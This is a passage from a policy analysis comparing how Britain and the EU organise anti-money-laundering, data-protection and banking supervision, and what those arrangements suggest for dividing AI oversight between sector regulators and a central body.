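| Supervisors | Membership bodies | Mostly public bodies | Weakens it, because the regulators do not depend on members |
| Rules | One set of Regulations | A different statute for each regulator | Makes inconsistency likelier, but merging regulators would cure less of it |
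| Companies | About 60,000 firms | A few leading developers and a vast number of deployers | Strengthens it for developers and weakens it for deployers |
| Faults | Mostly confined to one firm | One model can spread the same fault across many sectors | Strengthens it |
| Choice of regulator | Fairly open for accountants | Very limited | Weakens it |

The sector regulators' most important advantage is public ownership, but it does not free them from all pressure. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute on what AI regulation can learn from how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, found that the MHRA gets most of its money from the industry it regulates. Interviewees thought this gave companies influence over it. Parliament has told both the MHRA and the FCA to support their industries as well as protect the public.

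These aims can conflict. Smakman and Davies cite evidence that about two-thirds of medicines approved through faster routes work no better than existing ones, and that such medicines have more safety problems. An AI regulator with a duty to promote growth could face similar pressure to approve a product before the evidence was good enough. Unlike a bookkeeper, though, a medicines company cannot take its fees to a rival British regulator, so the MHRA risks less by being strict than a PBS does.

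AI regulators have no shared rulebook, so they are more likely than AML supervisors to disagree, but merging them would also be less useful. When the FCA takes over from the PBSs, it will apply the same Money Laundering Regulations to everyone. A merged AI regulator would have to apply data protection law, equality law, medical device law and many others. If a recruitment tool handled applicants' data properly but rejected too many women, it would comply with one law and might break another. To change that, Parliament would have to rewrite the laws, whether or not the regulators merged.

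The small number of AI developers is a reason to have a central body supervise them. A hundred specialists supervising ten developers could assign ten people to each. If they instead supervised the roughly 60,000 professional firms that RUSI expects to move to the FCA, each specialist would be responsible for 600 firms. Sector regulators would also no longer have to compete with one another to hire the few people who understand how these models work.

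However, the staff of a regulator with ten companies to watch would meet the same few people every week and might hope to work for them later at several times the salary. No single bookkeeper could put that kind of pressure on a PBS. Smakman and Davies warn that poorly funded regulators struggle to keep staff whom industry wants to hire, and can end up too close to the companies they oversee.

The clearest reason to centralize AI oversight more than AML supervision is that every business using a model is exposed to the same faults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 bookkeeping firms have not written down their money-laundering risks. Someone has to find and correct each one, and it makes little difference whether the inspectors work for one body or ten. But if 1,000 businesses use the same model and it handles dates badly, one good test could find the fault and one correction could remove it everywhere.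 Ten regulators each investigating their own share of those businesses would repeat much of the same work, and each might think the problem was limited to the businesses it oversees.

The third premise is therefore only half true. The PBSs' dependence on their members best explains their leniency, and AI's sector regulators have no such dependence. But these regulators are even more likely to duplicate work and miss the wider pattern, because they oversee different uses of the same few models.

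### The case for sector regulators

The best argument for sector regulators is that the danger of an error depends on details that only people in the sector are likely to know. A speech-to-text model that gets two words in every hundred wrong would be good enough for the notes of a sales meeting, but in a criminal trial one of those words could be the "not" in "I did not hit him".

A regulator also can't rely on stakes alone to decide which uses of AI need the most attention. An error in a message between a train driver and a signaller could kill people, so a regulator that knew only about AI might put railways at the top of its list. A rail inspector would know that drivers and signallers repeat important instructions back to each other, which catches many mistakes. The inspector might worry more about a maintenance log, which nobody reads back. To judge uses of AI properly, a central regulator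 would have to learn how courts, railways, hospitals, schools and banks work.

Sector regulators also have powers they can use now. MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". MacCarthy wanted a new regulator for digital industries such as social media and online marketplaces, but thought that, like any other sector regulator, it should deal with AI only in its own industries.

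Rules on how a product is used can also affect the companies that make it. New York City bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias. A company that sells such tools there has to make sure they can pass, or it will lose its customers. This works less well for a general-purpose model. If a developer sells to thousands of businesses in many industries, losing New York's recruiters as customers may not be enough to make it change the model.

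Merging regulators would also take years. Britain's AML reform was still before Parliament in 2026, eight years after FATF's criticism. During a similar reorganisation of AI oversight, experienced inspectors might leave and companies would not know whose advice to follow. Leading developers would release many new models in the meantime.

Several regulators can also correct one another's mistakes. In their study of medicines, Smakman and Davies found that separate institutions acted as useful checks. The MHRA decides whether a medicine is safe and effective. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) then decides whether the health service should pay for it, and can refuse if a cheaper one works as well. An independent commission of experts advises the MHRA on difficult cases. A company that won over one body would still have to persuade the others.

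The findings on finance were less encouraging. Smakman and Davies found that having several specialised regulators was partly a strength there too, but it had caused coordination problems and made the sector as a whole harder to oversee. Some people also claimed that industry could influence the smaller regulators more easily. The evidence came largely from interviews, workshops and earlier research, so it is more useful for identifying such problems than for measuring them.

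### What a central body could do better

The PBSs show that expertise alone does not make a supervisor effective. The Institute of Certified Bookkeepers knows more about bookkeeping than the FCA does, yet it chose whom to inspect based on who had filled in the software. RUSI rightly argues that a supervisor can target risks only if it "genuinely understands the population it is supervising", but the supervisor must also be willing to act on what it knows.

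AI regulators need to understand the technology as well as their sectors. The rail inspector can judge whether a wrong word matters but may not be able to tell why the model gets more words wrong for speakers with a Glasgow accent, or whether the latest version has made this worse. The British government set up a £10 million fund to help regulators with AI. Split equally among 13 of them, it would give each about £770,000. That is slightly more than the average PBS spends on AML each year, but the fund was temporary. Smakman and Davies doubted that this kind of funding would solve the problem. Larger regulators can add money from their own budgets, but the EHRC has little to spare.

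The economist Anton Korinek and others have proposed a separate agency for problems that general-purpose AI causes across sectors. MacCarthy, who leaves open whether the United States should create one, explains that such an agency would need much skill in machine learning but little knowledge of particular businesses. It could share what it learned with the specialised regulators and help them take a consistent technical approach. In the speech-to-text example, the agency would measure how many words the model gets wrong for different accents, and the rail regulator would decide how many errors are acceptable on a railway.

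This addresses much of the case for sector regulators without rejecting it. People who understand railways should judge whether a tool is safe for railways, but 13 regulators don't need to run the same tests on the same model. It also fits what Smakman and Davies found in medicines. The MHRA and NICE each add something because they ask different questions about the same medicine. Having 13 accountancy PBSs adds much less, since they all ask the same question, only about different firms.

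The fourth premise, that a less divided system would do better, is therefore plausible for testing models, collecting evidence from developers and responding to faults that affect many sectors. It is much weaker for deciding whether a particular hospital or railway should use a model. Even for the first three tasks, a central body would be of limited use without powers over developers. Most of the ten gaps that MPs identified in *Guardrails for growth* concern those powers.

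Supporters of a central regulator could reply that dividing the work this way creates a new boundary between regulators, and that Danske Bank shows the risk of such boundaries. If the speech-to-text model misheard a signaller, the central agency might blame the railway for using it without enough checks, while the rail regulator blamed the model. This risk is real, and a single regulator would have no other regulator to blame. But its railway and model-testing teams could still disagree, and if it got the answer wrong, there would be no other body to challenge it.

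Smakman and Davies recommend strengthening Britain's existing arrangements rather than replacing them. They want to give regulators and the bodies that support them more money and a firmer legal basis, and to monitor AI products after they go on sale, because a product can behave differently in a new setting or after an update. They also suggest an ombudsman who could help people with complaints about AI and direct them to the right regulator. The Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work could then have started with the ombudsman instead of a court.

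The example of British climate policy suggests that many bodies can work towards a common aim without a common regulator, but that the aim probably needs legal force. Before 2008, British governments set themselves non-binding targets for cutting carbon emissions, which achieved little. The Climate Change Act 2008 made the targets law and created an independent committee to report on progress, and citizens can take the government to court if it fails to act. No single agency took over regulating farms, power stations and cars. Britain's five principles for AI are still closer to the pre-2008 targets, because no regulator has a legal duty to follow them.

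## Coordination among regulators of equal rank

If Britain keeps its sector regulators, they will have to deal with shared AI problems together, though none can give the others orders. Regulators in other fields have tried at least four ways of working as equals: sharing intelligence through a common system, meeting in a forum, forming a college to supervise one company, and letting one regulator lead a case on behalf of the rest.

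### A test of success

It is more useful to judge cooperation between regulators by its effect on firms and the people they deal with than by its volume. Regulators usually report volume, such as how many meetings they held or papers they published. The Danish and Estonian supervisors would rate fairly well on that measure, because they exchanged letters about Danske Bank for years.

| Question | Counts as a result | Counts only as activity |
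|---|---|---|
| Did it close gaps? | A regulator acts on a problem that nobody was dealing with | More regulators join the network |
| Did it align decisions? | Similar firms get more similar treatment | Regulators publish a joint paper |
| Did it speed up action? | A firm corrects a fault sooner | Regulators meet more often |
| Did it settle disagreements? | Someone decides, and the others follow the decision | Regulators exchange views |

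Any arrangement also has to cope when two regulators disagree and when one of them does nothing.

An AI example shows how each design would work. Suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model, and the new version sometimes mixes up the files of two people with the same name. In one week in March, three British organisations notice something wrong:

- A hospital in Bristol finds that a summary of a patient's notes has left out her penicillin allergy and included another woman's medical history. Its software is a medical device, so the hospital tells the medicines regulator (MHRA).
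- An insurer in Norwich rejects a claim because of a fraud warning about a different customer. It tells the FCA.
- An employer in Derby turns down an applicant because his summary mentions another man's dismissal. Recruitment has no regulator of its own, so the employer tells the ICO.

Each regulator now has one report, which looks like one organisation's mistake.

### Britain's shared intelligence systems

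The simplest of the four designs is the Shared Intelligence Service, an FCA database on which AML supervisors can record the people they refuse. A supervisor that finds a warning, or "flag", against an applicant's name can ask the member that entered it for details. Members must answer these requests, and the FCA expects them to add information without being asked.

Members made 274 requests in 2025, according to OPBAS. The number of flags each member uploaded ranged from one to 255, so a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The applicant may have a clean record, or may have come from a supervisor that rarely records anything.

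The Financial Crime Information Network (FIN-NET) deals with particular cases. It links almost 100 organisations, including every UK police force, the National Crime Agency and some overseas regulators. A detective investigating a property developer, for example, can use a referral to ask a legal supervisor what it knows about the developer's solicitor. Members can also find out whether someone else is already investigating the same person and, if so, set up a joint group. About 85% of referrals get a reply.

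Only eight of the 22 PBSs belong to FIN-NET. In 2025 those eight sent 11 referrals in total and received 593, which suggests that they mainly supply information for other people's cases and make little use of the network for their own. The imbalance may have an innocent explanation, since police forces run many more investigations than accountancy bodies do, and a body that mostly finds missing paperwork has little reason to ask the police for information. The 11 referrals were also an increase on 2021, when PBSs sent five.

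PBSs also meet the police and one another in working groups. In OPBAS's latest reporting period, the accountancy group met twice and the legal group once, fewer meetings than before. Groups for Scotland and Northern Ireland met three times each. These meeting counts would not pass the test, and OPBAS seems to agree, since it wants "more examples of actionable intelligence sharing which demonstrably leads to interventions and disruptions".

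The high reply rate is the best evidence that these systems help. A supervisor that gets an answer learns something new, which can close a gap in detection. But OPBAS does not report how many people supervisors turned away because of a flag, or how much sooner they acted. The systems also do nothing to align decisions. If two supervisors see the same flag and only one admits the applicant, nobody decides which was right. If a supervisor uploads nothing, the others may never notice, because they cannot ask about a person they have no reason to suspect. OPBAS can press a PBS to share more, but AI regulators have no equivalent body above them.

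A similar database of AI faults could connect the reports from Bristol, Norwich and Derby within days, and it would probably be cheap. It would work only if the regulators recorded which model and version were involved, because their descriptions of the fault may differ. The FCA might enter "claim wrongly rejected" and the ICO "inaccurate job application", and a search for either phrase would miss the other. But the hospital may not know the model or version if it bought its software from another company. Once the three regulators had found one another's reports, they would still have to agree on who should approach the developer.

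### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Britain already has a forum that could discuss such a case. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in June 2020, and the FCA became a full member the next year. Membership is voluntary. The DRCF says that it gives its members no formal advice or direction and that they remain individually accountable for their work.

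The forum's AI and Digital Hub, a one-year trial that began in April 2024, is the clearest evidence of what the forum can achieve. Companies could ask for free, informal advice on new products that raised questions for at least two of the four regulators. For example, a start-up whose chatbot helped people manage their debts might need to know what both the FCA and the ICO expected of it. Without the hub, it would have had to ask each regulator separately and reconcile the answers itself.

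One regulator took the lead on each question and drafted a reply, but every regulator involved had to approve the text. The DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports the results:

- The hub received 30 applications. It gave full advice to nine companies and some help to another 11.
- Replies took between 93 and 169 days. The target was eight weeks, so even the quickest was more than five weeks late.
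- The hub cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each company it helped.

The cost per company would probably fall in a permanent service, since £256,000 went on setting up the hub, and other companies can read the eight anonymised case studies it published. The delays are more worrying because some came from the hub's design. The regulators had different procedures for approving advice and differed in how much risk they would accept, and some were still working out their own policies. Many companies also needed help to frame their questions, which added to the delays.

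The DRCF commissioned an independent evaluation from the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services. By the DRCF's account, the evaluators found that companies understood the rules better and felt more confident, and that one company had made Britain a priority market after getting advice. These are real results, but they rest on what a small number of companies said about a free service. The regulators also reported that they had learned to work together more easily and had become more willing to share early drafts. The evaluators recommended a slightly larger hub and a more flexible eight-week target.

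The hub partly succeeded in aligning the regulators' advice. A joint reply saves a company from receiving two conflicting ones. However, the DRCF acknowledges that its advice was not yet fully cohesive, and its replies covered only the issues on which the regulators could take a position. When every regulator has to approve a text, the easiest way to handle a disagreement is to leave the subject out.

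The DRCF (2026) opened a second hub in October 2025, this time for companies developing AI agents. In April 2026 the four regulators said they wanted to coordinate more closely on agents, according to MLex's *Closer coordination on agentic AI adoption, risks sought by UK digital regulators* (2026). The DRCF's *Workplan 2026/27* (2026) includes a study of what consumers think about AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. This work may be useful, but the regulators could complete all of it without changing how they treat any company.

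The model that mixes up people's files would be a harder test for the forum than the hub was, because companies came to the hub voluntarily and nobody had been harmed. The FCA and the ICO could use the forum to compare the insurer's report with the employer's, but the MHRA is not a member, so the most dangerous of the three reports might not come up. If the MHRA were invited, it might want the developer to withdraw the update at once, while the FCA might think it enough to warn insurers. The forum could not choose between them, and if the FCA decided to do nothing, the forum could not make it act.

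### The EU's anti-money-laundering colleges

A forum brings together regulators with related interests, whereas a supervisory college consists of the supervisors of one company. Guidelines issued in December 2019 require EU supervisors to set up an AML college for any financial firm that operates in at least three member states. A lead supervisor calls the meetings and collects information from the others. Banking supervisors and national financial intelligence units, which receive reports of suspicious transactions, often take part too. In 58% of colleges, the firm also attends part of a meeting to describe its controls and answer questions.

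A supervisory college might have helped with Danske Bank. The Danish and Estonian supervisors would have had to report their findings at the same meeting as the supervisors of Danske's other foreign branches, instead of writing to each other. Someone there might have asked why the same warning kept recurring.

There were 258 AML colleges in May 2025, according to the EBA's *Report on the functioning of AML/CFT colleges in 2024-25* (2025). Most had three to five members, but the largest had 32. The EBA belonged to all of them and graded their progress on six points.

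| What the EBA wanted colleges to do | Progress |
|---|---|
| Set themselves up properly and bring in the right members | Largely implemented |
| Have better discussions at meetings | Largely implemented |
| Keep in touch between meetings | Largely implemented |
| Match the number and type of meetings to the risk | Partially implemented |
| Look for problems that call for a common approach or joint action | Partially implemented |
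| Compare methods of supervision and learn from one another | Not implemented |

Colleges did best at exchanging information and worst at using it to supervise firms more consistently. Only 19% had agreed on a common approach or joint action. Two colleges had arranged joint inspections, and five had agreed to focus on the same parts of a firm's business.

A small payment company with sound controls may need no joint action, so a low share is not necessarily a failure. The nine colleges whose meetings EBA staff attended are stronger evidence, because the EBA chose them mainly for their high risks and the firms' extensive cross-border business. Most made no serious attempt to find common concerns. In one, several supervisors had found similar problems at the same firm, but nobody suggested aligning the remedies they would demand.

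Another college got further, identifying a shared problem and agreeing on a response. When that response proved insufficient, its members did not consider tougher measures, and the problem remained unresolved. No member had broken the agreement, but the college had made nobody responsible for the next step if the first attempt failed.

The EBA also found that many colleges met too often. Many lead supervisors held one meeting a year regardless of risk, which left them less time for the firms that mattered most and caused some members to miss meetings. This is a good reason not to measure success by the number of meetings. The EBA's *Colleges on anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism* (2024) had identified the same two weaknesses a year earlier, so publishing them had not been enough to correct them.

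The lead supervisor can propose a common approach but cannot force the other members to adopt it or to take part. Eight lead supervisors told the EBA that they struggled to get every member to participate, or even to reply to an invitation. Some who attended knew too little about their own authority's recent work to contribute much. The EU's new AML authority took over the monitoring of colleges in January 2026.

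British regulators could form a college for each leading AI developer. In the example, the MHRA, the FCA and the ICO would hear about all three incidents together and could question the developer jointly. The developer could not then tell each regulator separately that the customer was at fault. But if the college met every November, the fault reported in March would have to wait eight months unless someone called a special meeting. Only 11 of the 258 AML colleges had ever reported holding one. And if the developer offered a small correction that did not work, the problem could remain unresolved, as happened in one AML college.

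### One lead authority for data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, comes closest to giving regulators of equal rank a way to reach a binding decision. Each member state has its own data protection authority. Under the "one-stop shop", a company that operates in several countries deals mainly with the authority in the country of its main establishment, which is where it decides how to use data (Access Now, 2022). Many large technology companies have chosen Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

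Suppose a woman in Vienna complains about a social network with its European headquarters in Dublin. She can complain to the Austrian authority in German, and the case then goes through these steps:

1. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Irish one, which investigates.
2. The Irish authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, including Austria's.
3. They have four weeks to object, and must give reasons.
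4. The Irish authority either revises its draft or, if it rejects the objections, refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit.
5. The board votes, and the Irish authority has to adopt a final decision that follows the result.

The lead authority therefore does most of the work, but other authorities can overrule it. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in *5 years* (2023) that other authorities routinely outvoted Ireland to force tougher action. The Irish authority challenged three of the board's decisions in court, arguing that the board had no power to make it investigate further. The EU's General Court rejected its case in January 2025.

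The EBA's board, by contrast, voted down a finding that two of its own members had broken the law in supervising Danske Bank. Data protection authorities may find it easier to be strict because they vote on what should happen to a company. Their decision may embarrass a fellow authority, but they do not have to find that the authority broke the law.

The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 414 new cross-border cases that year, up from 350 in 2024, and 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. The board made no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year running, according to Mondaq. It takes this as a sign that authorities are getting better at reaching consensus. That may be true, particularly as they were still finishing hundreds of cases. But the board would also have had no disputes to settle if lead authorities had sent out few drafts on difficult subjects, or if the others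 had stopped objecting.

A company may still go to court after a decision settles a disagreement between regulators. The EDPB was a party to 15 court cases in 2025, mostly attempts to overturn its binding decisions. Meta's challenge to a 2022 decision about children's data on Instagram was still pending.

### When the lead authority is slow

The main complaint about the one-stop shop has been that it is slow. The Data Protection Commission's *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* shows how many of the complaints received each year the commission had concluded by the end of April 2023.

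| Year of complaint | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concluded by 30 April 2023 | 92% | 89% | 80% | 73% | 25% |

About one in 12 people who complained in 2018 was still waiting almost five years later. Of the complaints the Irish authority concluded as lead regulator, 83% ended in an amicable settlement. A settlement can be the best outcome for someone who only wants a company to delete an old photograph, but it does not produce a ruling that protects other users.

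The campaign group noyb, which brings many complaints against technology companies, waited longer. In mid-2024 its pending Irish cases had been open for an average of just over three years, and its closed ones had taken 16 months, according to noyb's *DPC (Ireland)*. Its experience is not typical because it tends to bring test cases that companies contest, but decisions in those cases would also affect the most people.

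The reasons for the delays are disputed. ICCL thought a lack of money was not the main one, because Ireland's data protection budget was already among the EU's five largest. But Ireland's workload was unusual. Ten companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints it handled as lead authority, and about a quarter of its open complaints depended on a wider inquiry, so one slow inquiry could delay many complaints. Lead authorities in other countries also had backlogs, and had concluded only 48% of the complaints Ireland had passed to them.

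Ireland has since become one of the toughest authorities, at least by fines. It imposed only four in 2025, but they came to €531 million, nearly half of the total for all countries that apply the GDPR. Almost all of the €531 million came from a single fine on TikTok.

The other authorities have limited options when the lead does nothing. In an emergency, any authority can take measures in its own country for up to three months, and can ask the board for an urgent decision that would make them final. Norway used this procedure against Meta's targeted advertising in 2023, and the board instructed Ireland to impose a lasting ban across Europe. A report quoted in TechCentral.ie's 2021 article *Data Protection Commissioner fails to resolve 98% of Big Tech GDPR cases* therefore exaggerated when it claimed that no other authority could intervene once Ireland had asserted its lead. But an authority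 using the procedure normally has to show that the matter is urgent, which is difficult when the complaint is that a case has dragged on for years.

### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has now set time limits through rules that became law in December 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Further specifying procedural rules*. They will cover cases opened or lodged after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

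The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), requires the lead authority to share its thinking much earlier. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead must send the other authorities a summary of the facts, the issues and the planned scope of the investigation. If they cannot agree on the scope of a complaint-based case, the lead must ask the board to decide. At present, the other authorities may not learn until the draft decision, perhaps years later, that the lead never investigated the point they cared about most. The dispute that took Ireland to court was largely of this kind.

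The lead must then produce a draft decision within 15 months of confirming that it is in charge. It can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is complex. The deadline for simple cases is 12 months.

These deadlines have only moderate force. A late decision is still valid, which is sensible because a company could otherwise escape a fine when its regulator was slow. But a lead that delays may lose some control. If it extends the deadline and then misses it, another authority that has warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country without proving urgency. A court must also take missed deadlines into account when someone complains that an authority has failed to handle their case.

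This arrangement has an odd gap, because the shortcut applies only after a formal extension. If the lead lets the first 15 months pass without asking for more time, the other authorities seem to be left with the ordinary emergency procedure. Whether the deadlines work will not be clear for several years, because the first cases under the new rules could take until the middle of 2029 to reach a draft.

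The one-stop shop does not cover AI developers with no establishment in the EU. They have no lead authority, so each national data protection authority can investigate them separately. The authorities coordinate through a forum instead, a taskforce that the EDPB set up for ChatGPT and extended in 2025 to all generative AI. They use it to exchange information about their investigations into these developers and to coordinate their public statements.

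### A lead regulator for the shared fault

Britain could adapt the one-stop shop to its AI regulators. The ICO would be the obvious lead for the model that mixes up people's files. It already has authority over the hospital, the insurer and the employer, because all three use personal data, and it may be able to demand information from the developer. The MHRA and the FCA would send it their reports, and the developer would have to explain the fault only once.

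The EU's new timetable would be far too slow. If the ICO took charge in March, it would have until June to summarise the issues and until the following June to produce a draft decision, or a year longer with an extension. The developer might have replaced the model several times by then. The MHRA would therefore need to keep its power to take the hospital's software off the market immediately, as a data protection authority can act in an emergency. A lead regulator for AI would also need deadlines of days or weeks to find out what had gone wrong.

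Disagreements between sector regulators would be harder to settle than they are under the GDPR. When the Austrian and Irish authorities disagree, they are interpreting the same law, and a board of similar authorities can vote on what it means. The MHRA and the FCA enforce different laws, so a majority of British regulators could not sensibly vote that a medical device was safe if the MHRA thought it was not. Nor could the ICO decide on the FCA's behalf whether an insurer had treated its customers fairly.

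It would make more sense for the ICO to lead only on the questions that all three regulators share: which version of the model caused the errors, how often they occurred, and whether the developer's correction worked. Each regulator would then decide what its own organisations had to do. If the ICO failed to produce its findings on time, the MHRA or the FCA could take over.

This would probably be the best of the four designs for the three organisations, but it would give the regulators no new powers. If the ICO established that the update was at fault and the developer refused to withdraw it, the regulators could do little more than stop the hospital, insurer and employer from using the model. The ICO could perhaps also restrict how the developer handled personal data on customers' behalf.

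## Central bodies with direct powers

None of the four forms of cooperation gives a regulator new powers. A government that wants more than cooperation can set up a central body to supervise firms directly. There are two main designs. In one, the central body supervises the riskiest or most important firms and leaves the rest to existing supervisors. The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised banks this way since 2014. In the other, the central body takes over one function for every firm, as the FCA is due to do with AML supervision of British lawyers and accountants.

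### The largest banks in the euro area

Until November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. A national supervisor had reasons to be lenient with a large local bank, which employed thousands of voters and often lent to the government. When some of these banks got into trouble after 2008, other countries had to help pay for the rescues.

The ECB now supervises any bank that meets at least one of these tests:

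- It has assets of more than €30 billion.
- Its assets exceed both €5 billion and 20% of its country's annual economic output.
- It is one of the three most important banks in its country.
- It does a lot of business across borders.
- It has asked for or received help from the euro area's rescue funds.

A little over 110 banking groups qualify, and they hold more than four-fifths of the sector's assets. National supervisors keep roughly 2,000 smaller banks.

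The tests rely mostly on size because it is easy to measure, but a cautious bank with €31 billion in assets can be safer than a reckless one with €29 billion. The law therefore allows exceptions in special circumstances. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German development bank, went to court to claim one, arguing that it was low-risk and that German supervisors could oversee it adequately. The EU's highest court ruled against it in May 2019. The bank still left ECB supervision within weeks, because EU legislators had exempted it and some similar banks from the underlying banking rules. A bank that only shrinks must stay below the thresholds for three years in a row before it can leave.

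A joint team led by an ECB official supervises each bank. The leader usually comes from a different country than the bank, and most of the other members come from national supervisors. For a bank based in Milan with subsidiaries in Vienna and Munich, Italian, Austrian and German supervisors would work together from one file. An Austrian member who found a weakness would not have to write to the Italian supervisor and wait for the bank's own assurance to come back, as the Estonian supervisor did with Danske Bank.

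This arrangement leaves the ECB dependent on national staff. The European Court of Auditors found in 2016 that the ECB led only about 12% of on-site inspections.

The ECB can also give national supervisors general instructions about smaller banks, and can take over the direct supervision of any of them. In 2019 Latvia's supervisor asked it to do this for PNB Banka, which was already in difficulty. The ECB took over in April and declared the bank failing in August. It may have been stricter than the Latvian supervisor, or the bank may already have been beyond saving.

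### Effects on lending and risk

Before the ECB took over supervision, it reviewed the accounts of 130 banks. It found that 25 of them were short of capital by a total of €25 billion, although 12 had already raised enough by the time it published the results.

Banks knew this review was coming. *The Unintended Consequences of the Launch of the Single Supervisory Mechanism in Europe* (Fiordelisi, Ricci and Stentella Lopes, 2017) compared banks that expected to move to ECB supervision with banks that expected to stay under national supervision. The first group cut their lending more and increased their capital ratios. A bank with €8 of capital for every €100 of loans can reach a 10% ratio by raising another €2 from investors or by shrinking its loans to €80. Shrinking is often easier for the bank, but its customers lose €20 of credit. The study covers only the short run, and large banks were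 also adjusting to new international capital rules at the time.

In *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking*, Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2020) studied what happened afterwards, using 15 European credit registers, which are official records of individual loans to firms. Under ECB supervision, banks lent less to the riskiest firms and more to firms that were keeping up with their repayments. The change was greatest in countries under financial stress. The researchers, several of whom worked at the ECB, attribute the effect to the number and quality of the ECB's staff rather than its distance from local interests, so a national supervisor with similar staffing might have achieved much the same.

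Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, used German data to compare how much capital different banks held against loans to the same firm. That amount depends on a risk weight, which large banks often calculate with their own models:

capital required = loan × risk weight × 8%

On a €10 million loan, a risk weight of 50% requires €400,000 of capital and a risk weight of 60% requires €480,000, so a bank saves money if its supervisor accepts a low estimate. Banks that moved to ECB supervision had to hold more capital for the same borrower than banks that stayed with the local supervisor. The local supervisor had favoured larger banks, and the ECB ended this.

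Consistency had drawbacks. The banks' risk models became less informative under the ECB, which knew less about the banks than local supervisors had. Some particularly risky lending also moved to smaller banks outside the ECB's direct supervision. Firms that relied on the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales, investment and employment.

These studies are good evidence that a central supervisor can reduce inconsistent treatment of similar firms, which was the PBSs' clearest failing. It is harder to establish whether central supervision prevents bank failures. Bad loans fell from about 7.5% of lending in 2015 to around 2% in the early 2020s, but the economy also recovered, and governments helped banks to sell bad loans.

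### The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority

The ECB's remit did not include money laundering. By February 2018 it had directly supervised the finances of ABLV, a Latvian bank, for more than three years, while Latvia was responsible for supervising the bank's AML controls. That month the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale laundering. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared the bank to be failing.

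The EU has since created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), based in Frankfurt. According to AMLA (2025), it will directly supervise 40 of the most complex high-risk financial institutions or groups from 2028. National supervisors will continue to supervise the others.

To be considered, an institution must operate in at least six EU countries. Supervisors then work out its "residual risk", the risk that remains after allowing for its controls. If two payment companies each operate in eight countries and serve similar customers, but only one checks those customers well, only the other is likely to be rated high-risk. If more than 40 institutions are high-risk, those in the most countries generally come first. AMLA can also add an institution from a country that would otherwise have none on the list.

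This only works if a high score means the same thing in every member state. AMLA has therefore drafted a common method. National supervisors will use it for all the financial firms they oversee, and AMLA will use it to choose its 40. The British PBSs never had a common method, and their ratings of similar solicitors varied widely.

A common method still depends on accurate information. Danske Bank operated in more than six EU countries in 2013, so it would have passed the first test. But its supervisors found nothing seriously wrong that year, so they might not have rated it high-risk until after the peak of the suspicious payments.

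AMLA's indirect powers are meant to cover such cases. If a financial firm outside the 40 seems to be seriously breaking the rules, AMLA can ask the national supervisor to investigate and act. If the supervisor does not, AMLA can ask the European Commission for permission to supervise the firm itself. A national supervisor can also ask AMLA to take over supervision of a firm. For lawyers, accountants and other non-financial businesses, AMLA can review the supervisors and make recommendations but cannot take over supervision, so its role there is that of a meta-supervisor, much like OPBAS.

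A chair and five other full-time members, none of whom represent national supervisors, will make decisions about individual firms. This avoids the EBA's problem in the Danske case, where supervisors voted on whether two of their colleagues had broken the law.

AMLA has no results yet because it has not begun to supervise any institution directly. It spent 2026 testing its method with national supervisors and is due to choose the 40 institutions in 2027. A large fine in 2029 might reflect good supervision or years of neglect before AMLA took over. Risky loans have moved to smaller banks, which is a reason to watch the firms outside the 40 as closely as those on the list.

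### Sixty thousand British firms

Britain has chosen full consolidation for the legal and accountancy sectors, after considering three other options. Clause 14 of the Financial Services and Markets Bill provides the legal basis. The Law Society of Scotland's *Financial Services and Markets Bill Second Reading Briefing* (2026) notes that the transfer will come through secondary legislation after the bill becomes law.

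| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2026 | The government introduces the bill in the House of Lords |
| 15 September 2026 | The bill reaches the House of Commons |
| 24 November 2026 | A Commons committee begins to examine it |
| Before the end of 2028 | The FCA expects to start supervising the first firms |
| Mid-2030 | The FCA aims to supervise all the firms |

The bill was still in committee on 27 November, when Parliament last updated the bill's page (UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)). A Treasury minister, Lord Pitt-Watson, gave the Lords the last two dates, as Rose (2026) reports in *FCA to start taking on AML oversight from 2028*. On that timetable, the reform will be complete 12 years after FATF criticised the supervision of these professions.

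The FCA will have more tools than most PBSs. HM Treasury's *Anti-Money Laundering/Counter Terrorist-Financing (AML/CTF) Supervision Reform* (2026) confirms that the FCA will keep a public register of the firms it supervises and test whether their owners and managers are "fit and proper". This test covers competence, integrity and past compliance as well as criminal convictions. The FCA will also be able to direct a firm to take particular steps or appoint an independent expert to report on the firm.

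The FCA's normal procedure for fines suits serious cases, but using it to fine a bookkeeper a few hundred pounds for failing to register would cost far more than the fine. The Treasury plans to consult on a quicker procedure for minor breaches. Without one, the FCA might leave these breaches unpunished, a habit that OPBAS criticised in the PBSs.

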